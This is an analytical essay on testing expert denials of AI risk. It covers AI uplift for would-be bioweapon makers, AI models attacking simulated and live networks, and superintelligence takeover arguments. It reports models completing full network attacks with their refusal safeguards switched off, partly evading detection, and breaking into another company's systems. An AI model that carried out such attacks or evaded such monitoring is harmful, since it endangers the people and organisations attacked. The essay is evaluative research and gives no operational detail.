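Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, makes the sceptical case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that a written protocol contains only what its authors could put into words. It omits their tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing the work, often without noticing they have it. Instructions from an AI system are also only words, so they cannot supply this skill. She adds that a user without it won't be able to tell when the instructions are wrong.

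Her best evidence comes from the Soviet Union. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive protocols to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not produce the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them. The whole effort took five years. The last three were spent adapting the process to the local equipment and conditions, and the product still differed from the original. A Soviet smallpox weapon had similar problems when production moved to another site.

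Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that no single person holds all the necessary knowledge. Some of it is held collectively by a team and is lost when the team breaks up, and some depends on how an organisation arranges its work. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because the precautions that hide a programme also stop its members learning from each other.

Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014), cite her research and Kathleen Vogel's on state programmes, as well as studies of would-be terrorists. One of these studies concerns Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995 but failed in its attempts at biological weapons. That study suggested that biological weapons need more hands-on knowledge than chemical ones, which a chemist might be able to make from documents. But the cult may also have lacked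 textbook knowledge. Some analysts suspect that its chief biologist, who had a doctorate, misunderstood a basic fact about the organism he was working with, a mistake that a textbook or a chatbot could have corrected.

The sociologist Harry Collins has argued that people need tacit knowledge even to use a bread machine that comes with a manual. (This example helps the other side too, since most people who buy a bread machine do end up with bread.)

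Sceptics were making this argument long before chatbots. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014), Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris identified five "myths" in the usual story that biology was becoming easy for outsiders. Ouagrham-Gormley says that people have expected each new technique since the 1980s, including DNA synthesis and gene editing, to remove the need for expertise. If she is right, those predictions have a poor record. But each concerned a tool that users had to learn to operate, whereas an AI system can answer users' questions while they learn.

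*Tacit Knowledge*, a sceptical essay from Second Thoughts, argues that the dispute depends on which part of making a weapon is hard. AI makes a great deal of difference if the hard part is finding information, but helps less, "at least for now", if it is physical work that depends on feel and years of practice.

### Replies to the argument

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier gives a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to make a large bomb. They also report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. Neither example shows that a novice could make a biological weapon. Making the bomb took chemistry, which the study of Aum Shinrikyo had already distinguished from biology. The conversations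 with the models show what information they could provide, as judged by people able to recognise a correct answer.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make a better objection in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. All three write for SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs months or years to learn to adapt a protocol to local conditions, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They also note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, so basic competence can't be rare.

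Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic ones of these skills. The staff at Stepnogorsk surely had those and still took five years, but they were trying to produce a finished weapon on an industrial scale. Their delay is good evidence about large weapons programmes but weaker evidence about less ambitious projects.

### What the models know

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most respondents expected it would take until after 2030 for AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's o3 had matched that team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

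Each question on the test lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Someone with an independent 80 per cent chance of judging each statement correctly will therefore get only $0.8^6 \approx 26$ per cent of six-statement questions right. Expert virologists, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues, averaged about 22 per cent. According to METR, o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on questions from their own specialties.

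This refuted the forecast that AI would not match specialists on such questions until the 2030s. It also weakened any version of the tacit-knowledge argument that relies on troubleshooting being too subtle to put into words, since the model was working from words and pictures. It does not refute Ouagrham-Gormley's version, because she accepts that people can write down some tacit knowledge, but not all of it.

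The median expert in the survey also put the chance of a human-caused epidemic (including an accidental one) with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year. If AI matched the top team on the test in early 2026, the median estimate for 2028 was 1.5 per cent.

An expert who held both views consistently must have thought a pass unlikely. If $p$ is the chance of a pass and $r$ is the risk without one, then

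$$0.3 = 1.5\,p + r\,(1-p),$$

and since $r$ can't be negative, $p$ is at most 20 per cent. With $r$ at 0.2 per cent, $p$ is about 8 per cent. When the unlikely thing happened, this expert should have raised her estimate of the risk to about 1.5 per cent, or else explained why the pass mattered less than she had thought.

The next survey suggests that people did not raise their estimates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how the Institute questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after August 2025, when o3's result was already public. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, although the definition had widened to include outbreaks that cost a trillion dollars. The first group had predicted a fivefold rise. This was a different group with a larger share of generalists,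 so the survey does not show that members of the first group failed to revise their estimates as they had predicted.

One possible reason is that the first group did not separate what a model knows from what a novice can do. Its median estimate was 1.5 per cent if AI passed a written test, but only 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The second achievement is surely the more alarming. The two medians may differ only by chance, but respondents who were thinking hard about the distinction should have put them much further apart. (With stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of customers who order DNA, the 1.25 per cent fell to 0.4.)

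### What novices can do at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether untrained people can get the information the models contain. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, using either AI models from 2025 or only the internet, and handled no biological material. Ten had backgrounds outside science and alternated between the two conditions. The other 47 could program and usually did one longer task each.

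AI made the novices about three and a half times as accurate, raising their accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without it, while experts scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four problem sets where the two could be compared. An expert who had denied that AI could bring a beginner up to a specialist's level on written tests would have been wrong.

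Other results from the same study support the sceptics. On their own, the models often scored higher than novices who used them, so the novices must have rejected good answers or failed to draw them out. On one test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, while novices with AI scored only 25 per cent. Novices were also much too confident. Those with AI were right about 45 per cent of the time when they said they were completely certain. Ouagrham-Gormley would expect this of users who cannot judge the advice they are given.

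AI made no clear difference on one long design problem, where novices with it scored 53 per cent and those without it scored 58. All the novices had the main scientific paper on the subject, so the models' usual advantage may have been in finding the right source. But the comparison was flawed because the models did not have the paper and some refused to help.

Refusals were rare otherwise. About 90 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards.

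Newer models seem to help trained people too, at least with written plans. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, PhD biologists who used it wrote markedly better plans than those with only the internet, but the assessors considered none of the plans fully workable.

### What novices can do in a laboratory

Very few studies have put novices in a real laboratory. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues ran a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work. The participants tried to get ordinary laboratory bacteria to make a harmless protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, at least three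 of those four would be in the AI group about a quarter of the time by chance.

After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the other group, although it describes only one in the first round and one more in the second. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot could not show what a novice would do alone. Its most useful findings were about how the AI's help went wrong. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

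*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest study so far, a trial by the non-profit research group Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment they needed. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ran without their usual safety filters. The scientists judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

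Three of the five tasks formed the core: keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Together they represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

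The trial's advisory board included Vogel, whose research supports the tacit-knowledge argument, and a representative of an AI industry body that helped pay for the trial. A result in either direction would therefore have been hard to dismiss as one side's work.

Parry and colleagues had collected forecasts before anyone knew the outcome:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
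| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts fell between the superforecasters and the virologists. Specialists had been more accurate than superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament, so neither group is reliably better.

It may seem odd that virologists, who know the work best, made the worst forecasts. The theory of tacit knowledge offers an explanation. If experts don't notice much of their own skill, they will underestimate how hard the work is for someone without it. The virologists did not have unusual faith in AI. Their two medians differ by a factor of only 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters, and their large error was about what beginners can do with the internet. (There were only 17 virologists, so these figures are rough.)

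### How much the trial could detect

The trial tested the forecasts much better than it tested whether AI helps. If each novice with AI had really had a 27 per cent chance of success, four or fewer successes among 77 would happen less than once in a million trials, so the median forecast for the AI group was certainly too high. But the AI group had four successes and the other group had five, so two more lucky successes with AI would have reversed the order.

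Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they found, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The 95 per cent range for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the novices' chances to about a quarter or multiplied them by about two and a half. The forecasters' medians of 12 and 27 per cent imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside that range. The trial therefore refuted the success rates they forecast, but not quite the relative benefit they expected.

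Individual tasks gave more information because more people completed them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others, and 18 per cent produced the virus, against 12 per cent. The AI group did slightly worse at joining DNA, with 16 per cent succeeding against 18. Among people who attended nearly every session, the AI group's advantage in growing cells was statistically significant, but this was one of about ten such comparisons, and one in ten will often look significant by chance.

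Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Nobody can finish a later step without finishing the earlier ones, so if AI merely persuades a few more people to start a task, the AI group can stay ahead at every step that follows. The result is therefore weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 tosses of a fair coin, which would happen less than once in 100,000 tries. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI most likely gave a modest benefit.

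The trial therefore supports experts who said that mid-2025 AI would not turn many beginners into competent virus-makers within eight weeks, but those who said it would not help beginners at all were probably wrong. The trial gives no direct evidence about longer projects, trained users or later models.

### Unpractised hands or bad advice

Even if a sceptic predicted the result correctly, her reason matters. A better chatbot may not help the novices much if they failed because they lacked hands-on practice, but if they failed because the chatbot gave them wrong answers, the next model may fix the problem.

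The trial gave some early signs that experts' advice was wrong. Growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on skills learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, so a recording can apparently replace some of what a beginner would learn by watching a colleague. Joining DNA, the one task in which the AI group did worse, involves a lot of planning at a computer, which a language model should be good at.

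In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND went back to the transcripts and notebooks to look at the step where participants chose their materials for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) went on to succeed. The other 44 appeared to have failed in the lab work.

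But many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. Much of what looked like poor hand skill was poor planning, and the models had often given the wrong advice.

The 29 may have been the more careful participants, in which case the others would not have done as well even with perfect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done. Practical skill also mattered, since 17 of the 29 failed despite having a sound plan.

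They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so it is unsafe to use the trial as evidence about present systems. Four new leading models appeared while the trial was running, according to one of its authors, who writes for METR that such trials should take place about twice a year. He considers the cost of $1.9 million less of an obstacle than finding people able to run a trial. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described a trial with more advanced models as future work.

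After learning the result, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. These forecasts are close to denials that AI will make much difference to novices this decade, and a new trial could test them. The result was lower than the forecasters had expected, so they may now be giving it too much weight, particularly if it was largely due to errors that newer models don't make.

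### Who else might do the work

Both the trial and the tacit-knowledge argument concern a lone beginner who carries out advice by hand. An expert who denies the danger on this basis has ruled out only one route. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, still describes tacit knowledge as a significant barrier for non-experts, but adds that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. These experts already have hands-on skills. Trials with them would be harder to run, and neither the Los Alamos pilot nor the Active Site trial included any.

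A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), gives some evidence that trained scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory than at the desk. The report covers ordinary research, where saving a little time is a small benefit. For a dangerous project, it would matter more whether AI supplied the one piece of knowledge that a capable person lacked.

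A machine might also do the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into experiments and run the instruments. The person making the request does not need the manual skill, because other people have built it into the laboratory. Turner points out that people still set up the equipment, prepared the materials and dealt with some breakdowns. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, and did not test whether a novice could do anything dangerous. But they show that the argument "text cannot teach the hands" is incomplete, because it applies only if the user must do the work by hand.

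### Whether harm follows

No experiment can test the claim about harm directly, so the evidence for it comes from history and forecasts. Ouagrham-Gormley's history is strongest on this claim. She points out that an organism still has to be turned into a weapon, and that both the American and Soviet programmes lost material to contamination or had it fail at intermediate stages. An attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out and can escape notice while trying.

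The forecasters seem to agree that skill is only part of the problem. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.3 per cent if a future trial found that 5 per cent of novices with AI completed the core tasks, and 1.3 per cent if it found that 50 per cent did. A tenfold rise in the success rate therefore raised the estimated risk only about fourfold. The actual result changed their estimates very little. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

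Ten years without such an epidemic would not show who was right. If the risk is 0.3 per cent a year, the chance of getting through ten years without one is $0.997^{10}$, or 97 per cent. If the risk is 1.5 per cent a year, the chance is still 86 per cent. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore favour the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of only 1.13, which would hardly change anyone's mind. An expert who says that AI will not lead to a biological catastrophe could seem right for a long time, even if her estimate of the risk is five times too low.

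## Checking denials about AI and computer attacks

A computer attack happens entirely on computers, so an AI system can attempt every step without the manual skills that novices lacked in the biology trials. Testers can also build a network, have a model attack it and observe the result. Clear tests have therefore come much sooner for denials about AI hacking than for denials about biological weapons.

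An attacker first needs a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that an outsider could misuse, and then an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain access. Some experts doubted that AI could find vulnerabilities or write exploits unaided. Others accepted that AI could find flaws but doubted that this would matter.

### Two denials from 2024

The clearest dated denials came from the security researcher Chris Rohlf. In February 2024, he published *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (Rohlf, 2024), disputing a paper whose title made the opposite claim. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) then reported, in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, that AI agents had exploited publicly known flaws in real software. Rohlf answered in April with *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, pointing out that the test covered only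 15 flaws, mostly of familiar kinds in open-source web software.

This is a reasonable criticism of the experiment, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in his title. A small, easy test may not show that AI agents have an ability, but that doesn't show that they lack it.

"Cannot" was close to accurate in early 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives them tasks graded by the experience a person would need. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the models of early 2024 completed just over 10 per cent of the tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. But Rohlf's titles didn't limit the claim to that period, and by late 2025 the figure had risen to 50 per cent.

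Other doubts rested on how people were using the models at the time. An expert whom Gregory (2024) interviewed that September called language models "a co-pilot for hacking" because a person still had to instruct them. The expert also said the models had improved a lot in six months, which was a reason to expect that description to become outdated.

The design of the agents mattered too. Security writer Bruce Schneier's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* quotes a paper which found that single agents did poorly on flaws nobody had told them about, while teams of agents could exploit some of them. Anyone who concluded from tests of single agents that AI could not exploit such flaws would have made Bickerton's mistake of ruling out only one design.

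### Whether Mythos was marketing

On 7 April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, introduced a general-purpose Anthropic model that they called "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, reports the company's claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave about 40 organisations access so that they could repair their own software, an effort it named Project Glasswing.

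Many people suspected a sales pitch. The investor Marc Andreessen wondered whether Anthropic simply lacked the computing power for a general release. Schneier, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, agreed that the announcement was "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating it uncritically. But he thought the capability was real, because the model wrote effective exploits without human help.

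Both judgements can be right. The obvious way to check a claim by a company with a stake in it is an independent test, and one appeared within about a week. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure skill at building exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. Part of the dispute was over which version of the model people meant. Some sceptics had said that Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This was nearly true of an early version, but Anthropic's partners had received a later and much stronger one.

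By late April Schneier had settled on the description "real but incremental". In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, he and Barath Raghavan warn that people overlook a large change when it arrives in small steps. The models of five years ago could not have found the same flaws, even if last year's models could have. An expert who compares each new model only with the one before it can call each one unimpressive for years and never notice that an old denial has become false.

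### Whether small models could do the same

The most widely quoted technical reply came from Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of AISLE, which sells its own system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reports that his team gave the flaws Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models that anyone can download, and that the models "recovered much of the same analysis".

But the team had shown the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint, according to AISLE's own caveat as quoted in a thread by evelinag (2026). This makes the task far easier. In an invented example, a program has 10,000 pieces of code, five of them faulty, and a small model flags four of the five along with 20 per cent of the sound pieces. The model looks 80 per cent accurate if it is tested only on the faulty pieces, but on the whole program it raises about 2,000 false alarms, so only about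 one alarm in 500 is correct. A reader of Schneier's blog made this objection, adding that small models often report a flaw in code that has already been fixed.

AISLE's defenders answered that nobody uses a bare model, and that a well-designed system around it can pick out suspicious code and supply the hints. In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort says that AISLE's system, using widely available models, matches Mythos at finding unknown flaws, and that the software's maintainers have confirmed every finding.

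Independent evidence supports part of this. Epoch AI recounts that the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already used several AI tools on it when they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but spending on the search had also jumped, so the counts don't show how much of the rise was due to a better model. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a big advance in building exploits, but less clearly one in finding flaws.

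*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that building exploits was also what had worried Anthropic most. Schneier thought the difference between finding flaws and building exploits gave defenders a temporary advantage, because a defender who finds a flaw can repair it without writing an exploit.

Even if Fort is entirely right that Mythos was not special, that is no reason to relax, because it means more people had the capability, and had it earlier. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the security specialist Venables describes companies that could not get Mythos, ran ordinary models on their own code instead, and "freaked out anyway" at what they found.

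### Whether repair is the real bottleneck

David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, accepted that Mythos could find flaws but denied that this mattered. "We've never had a problem finding vulnerabilities," he told Quiroz-Gutierrez. His profession finds them every day and leaves many unrepaired. He noted that, by Anthropic's account, more than 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos had found were still unrepaired.

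Lindner is probably right that repair is the bottleneck for defenders, but that makes easier exploitation more dangerous, because unrepaired flaws are tolerable only while few people can exploit them. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 publicly known flaws took a month or more to exploit. It then gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built working exploits for eight of the underlying flaws by itself. A user who takes three weeks to install a patch used to be fairly safe but may no longer be.

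(Anthropic adds that a real attacker must also choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.)

Schneier and Raghavan expect the effect to vary with the system. Phones, browsers and big internet services can be fixed quickly, so they think defenders will probably win there in the end. Cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems are harder to update, and there they expect perhaps a few years of constant attacks. Lindner also objected that intruders can already get in by impersonating somebody's boss. That is a good reason to expect little change at an organisation that is easy to fool, but not at one with well-trained staff and sound software.

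### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a complete attack. One range, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended network where the testers planted a route for the attacker. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Shah (2026) reports how a newer version of Mythos Preview did a month after the first in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. AISI published results for it on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

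| Reported | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

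Even a forecaster who trusted the trend would have expected the first of these successes later. In 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete half the time was doubling about every eight months, and had just passed one hour. Going from one hour to 20 takes $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ doublings, or about 35 months at that rate, so models would have reached 20 hours in the middle of 2028. In February 2026 AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which moves the date to early 2027. In May 2026 a model completed more than half its attempts at the 20-hour network. The comparison is rough, because a network with planted weaknesses may be easier than other tasks of the same length, but both estimates gave dates that were too late.

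In April AISI had written that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because its ranges had no active defenders. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* said that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", which turned a gap in AISI's tests into a denial. The article may still be right about Mythos Preview, which has no published result on Zero Energy, but nobody had evidence for the claim at the time.

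AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with a security company to fill this gap, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and quotes AISI's chief executive: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models received only a goal. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, tested them by experiment and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The expert who thought in 2024 that a model needed a person to instruct it at each stage would now have to withdraw that view.

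### What the December test leaves unproved

Twelve successes in twelve attempts show, with 95 per cent confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on this network at least 78 per cent of the time. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, since all twelve attempts were on the same one. That network, Zero Energy, is small and has no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a simpler network offers an intruder fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate.

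A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a first foothold, so the test does not show that they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so the result does not show what the public can do with them. However, by late 2025 AISI had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also estimated that models anyone can download, with safeguards users can remove, were only four to eight months behind the leading ones.

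The most important missing element is a defender. Zero Energy had automatic protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding. Another test suggests that this matters. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52 per cent of the time at evading detection, barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. (AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, so the word evidently covers a range of defences.)

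A sceptic can still say that these tests have not shown an AI system breaking into a well-defended network from outside while a competent team watches. That is accurate, but it describes only the tests. To deny that an AI system could do this, the sceptic has to argue that the defenders would usually win, and even that may not be enough. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of alerting somebody who stops it. The attack then succeeds with probability $0.95^{30}$, or about 21 per cent. An attacker who tries ten companies with defences like this, with independent chances, will get into at least one 91 per cent of the time, for about $1,700 in computing at the December price.

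There is also evidence from outside simulations. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts how OpenAI's models broke into the live systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. OpenAI now rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, one way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI says its results support the rating.

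### Whether attacks and losses have risen

Rohlf's denial was about what AI could do, while Lindner's "I don't think that really changes anything" was about its effect on the world, so test results on a simulated network can't refute Lindner's claim. By June 2026 few people still defended the first kind of denial. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued against restricting the release of language models, but he also called it "now uncontroversial" that they are powerful tools for automating both attack and defence.

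For several months the evidence supported people who denied an effect. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks to come, but officials still had not observed such a rise in the exploitation of flaws (Martin, in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

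Three weeks later, Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had observed such a rise since September. The two November statements are compatible. AI-assisted attacks can become more common while the total stays the same, if criminals who would have attacked anyway have started using AI. Victims also take time to notice and report attacks, so "no rise yet" is weak evidence in the first months after a new capability appears.

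The NCSC added that these attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave attackers no ability they could not already have had. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, partly through cheap models that anyone can download. This agrees with the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which predicts that AI will change the speed and scale of attacks more than attackers' goals. The denial that AI would make any difference to attackers has probably been proved wrong, but the narrower denial that it would bring a wave of attacks through previously unknown flaws has not yet been.

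Financial losses might seem a better measure, but they bear on the matter only loosely. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, before Mythos existed. In a survey that closed in June 2026, the median expert on the Institute's panel expected these losses:

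| Year | If AI progresses slowly | If AI progresses rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

From 2022 to 2025, losses grew by about 27 per cent a year. At that rate, they would reach about $27 billion in 2026 and $87 billion in 2031. The 2026 figure lies between the two forecasts, so a loss of that size would hardly help anyone decide between them. The 2031 figure is higher than both, so even the experts who imagined rapid progress expected growth in losses to slow. They may have had good reasons, but because the existing trend would already produce a large rise by 2031, such a rise would not by itself show that AI had caused it.

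The losses also don't measure how good AI is at finding software flaws. Many of the panel's members expected AI to increase losses mainly through deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages, which requires no skill at breaking into networks. Losses could therefore rise sharply even if AI were useless at finding flaws. They could also stay level while AI became extremely good at it, if defenders used the same models to repair their software first.

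Two other measurements would bear more directly on Lindner's denial. One is the time between a patch's release and the first attack on users who haven't installed it, which should shrink if AI makes exploits easier to develop. The other is the number of attacks that investigators trace to previously unreported flaws. Both would need to be compared with figures from before 2026, because attackers were exploiting unpatched and unknown flaws long before they had AI.

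## Deciding what to do when nobody can name the mechanism

Testers can see whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but they can't test a system that nobody has built. The hardest dispute about AI concerns such a system, a superintelligence, which would be far better than people at planning, persuading and inventing. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would kill everyone, though they accept that nobody can say exactly how. Their critics want a mechanism before they believe in the danger.

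### Predicting a loss without predicting the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays better chess than an ordinary grandmaster when he can't predict either player's moves. His best guess at the next move would be the same for both, but he expects Kasparov to win. The belief is testable even though it predicts no particular move, because it would be wrong if Kasparov lost. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through a strange city can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will get there. He needs to know only that the friend wants him to catch his flight and can find the way.

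Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares the chess program Deep Blue with a second program that picks its moves at random, using exactly the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's moves. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the other. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably strong for a reason you missed, while a surprising move by the random program is probably a blunder. The argument fails in a very simple game, such as noughts and crosses, where we already know the best play.

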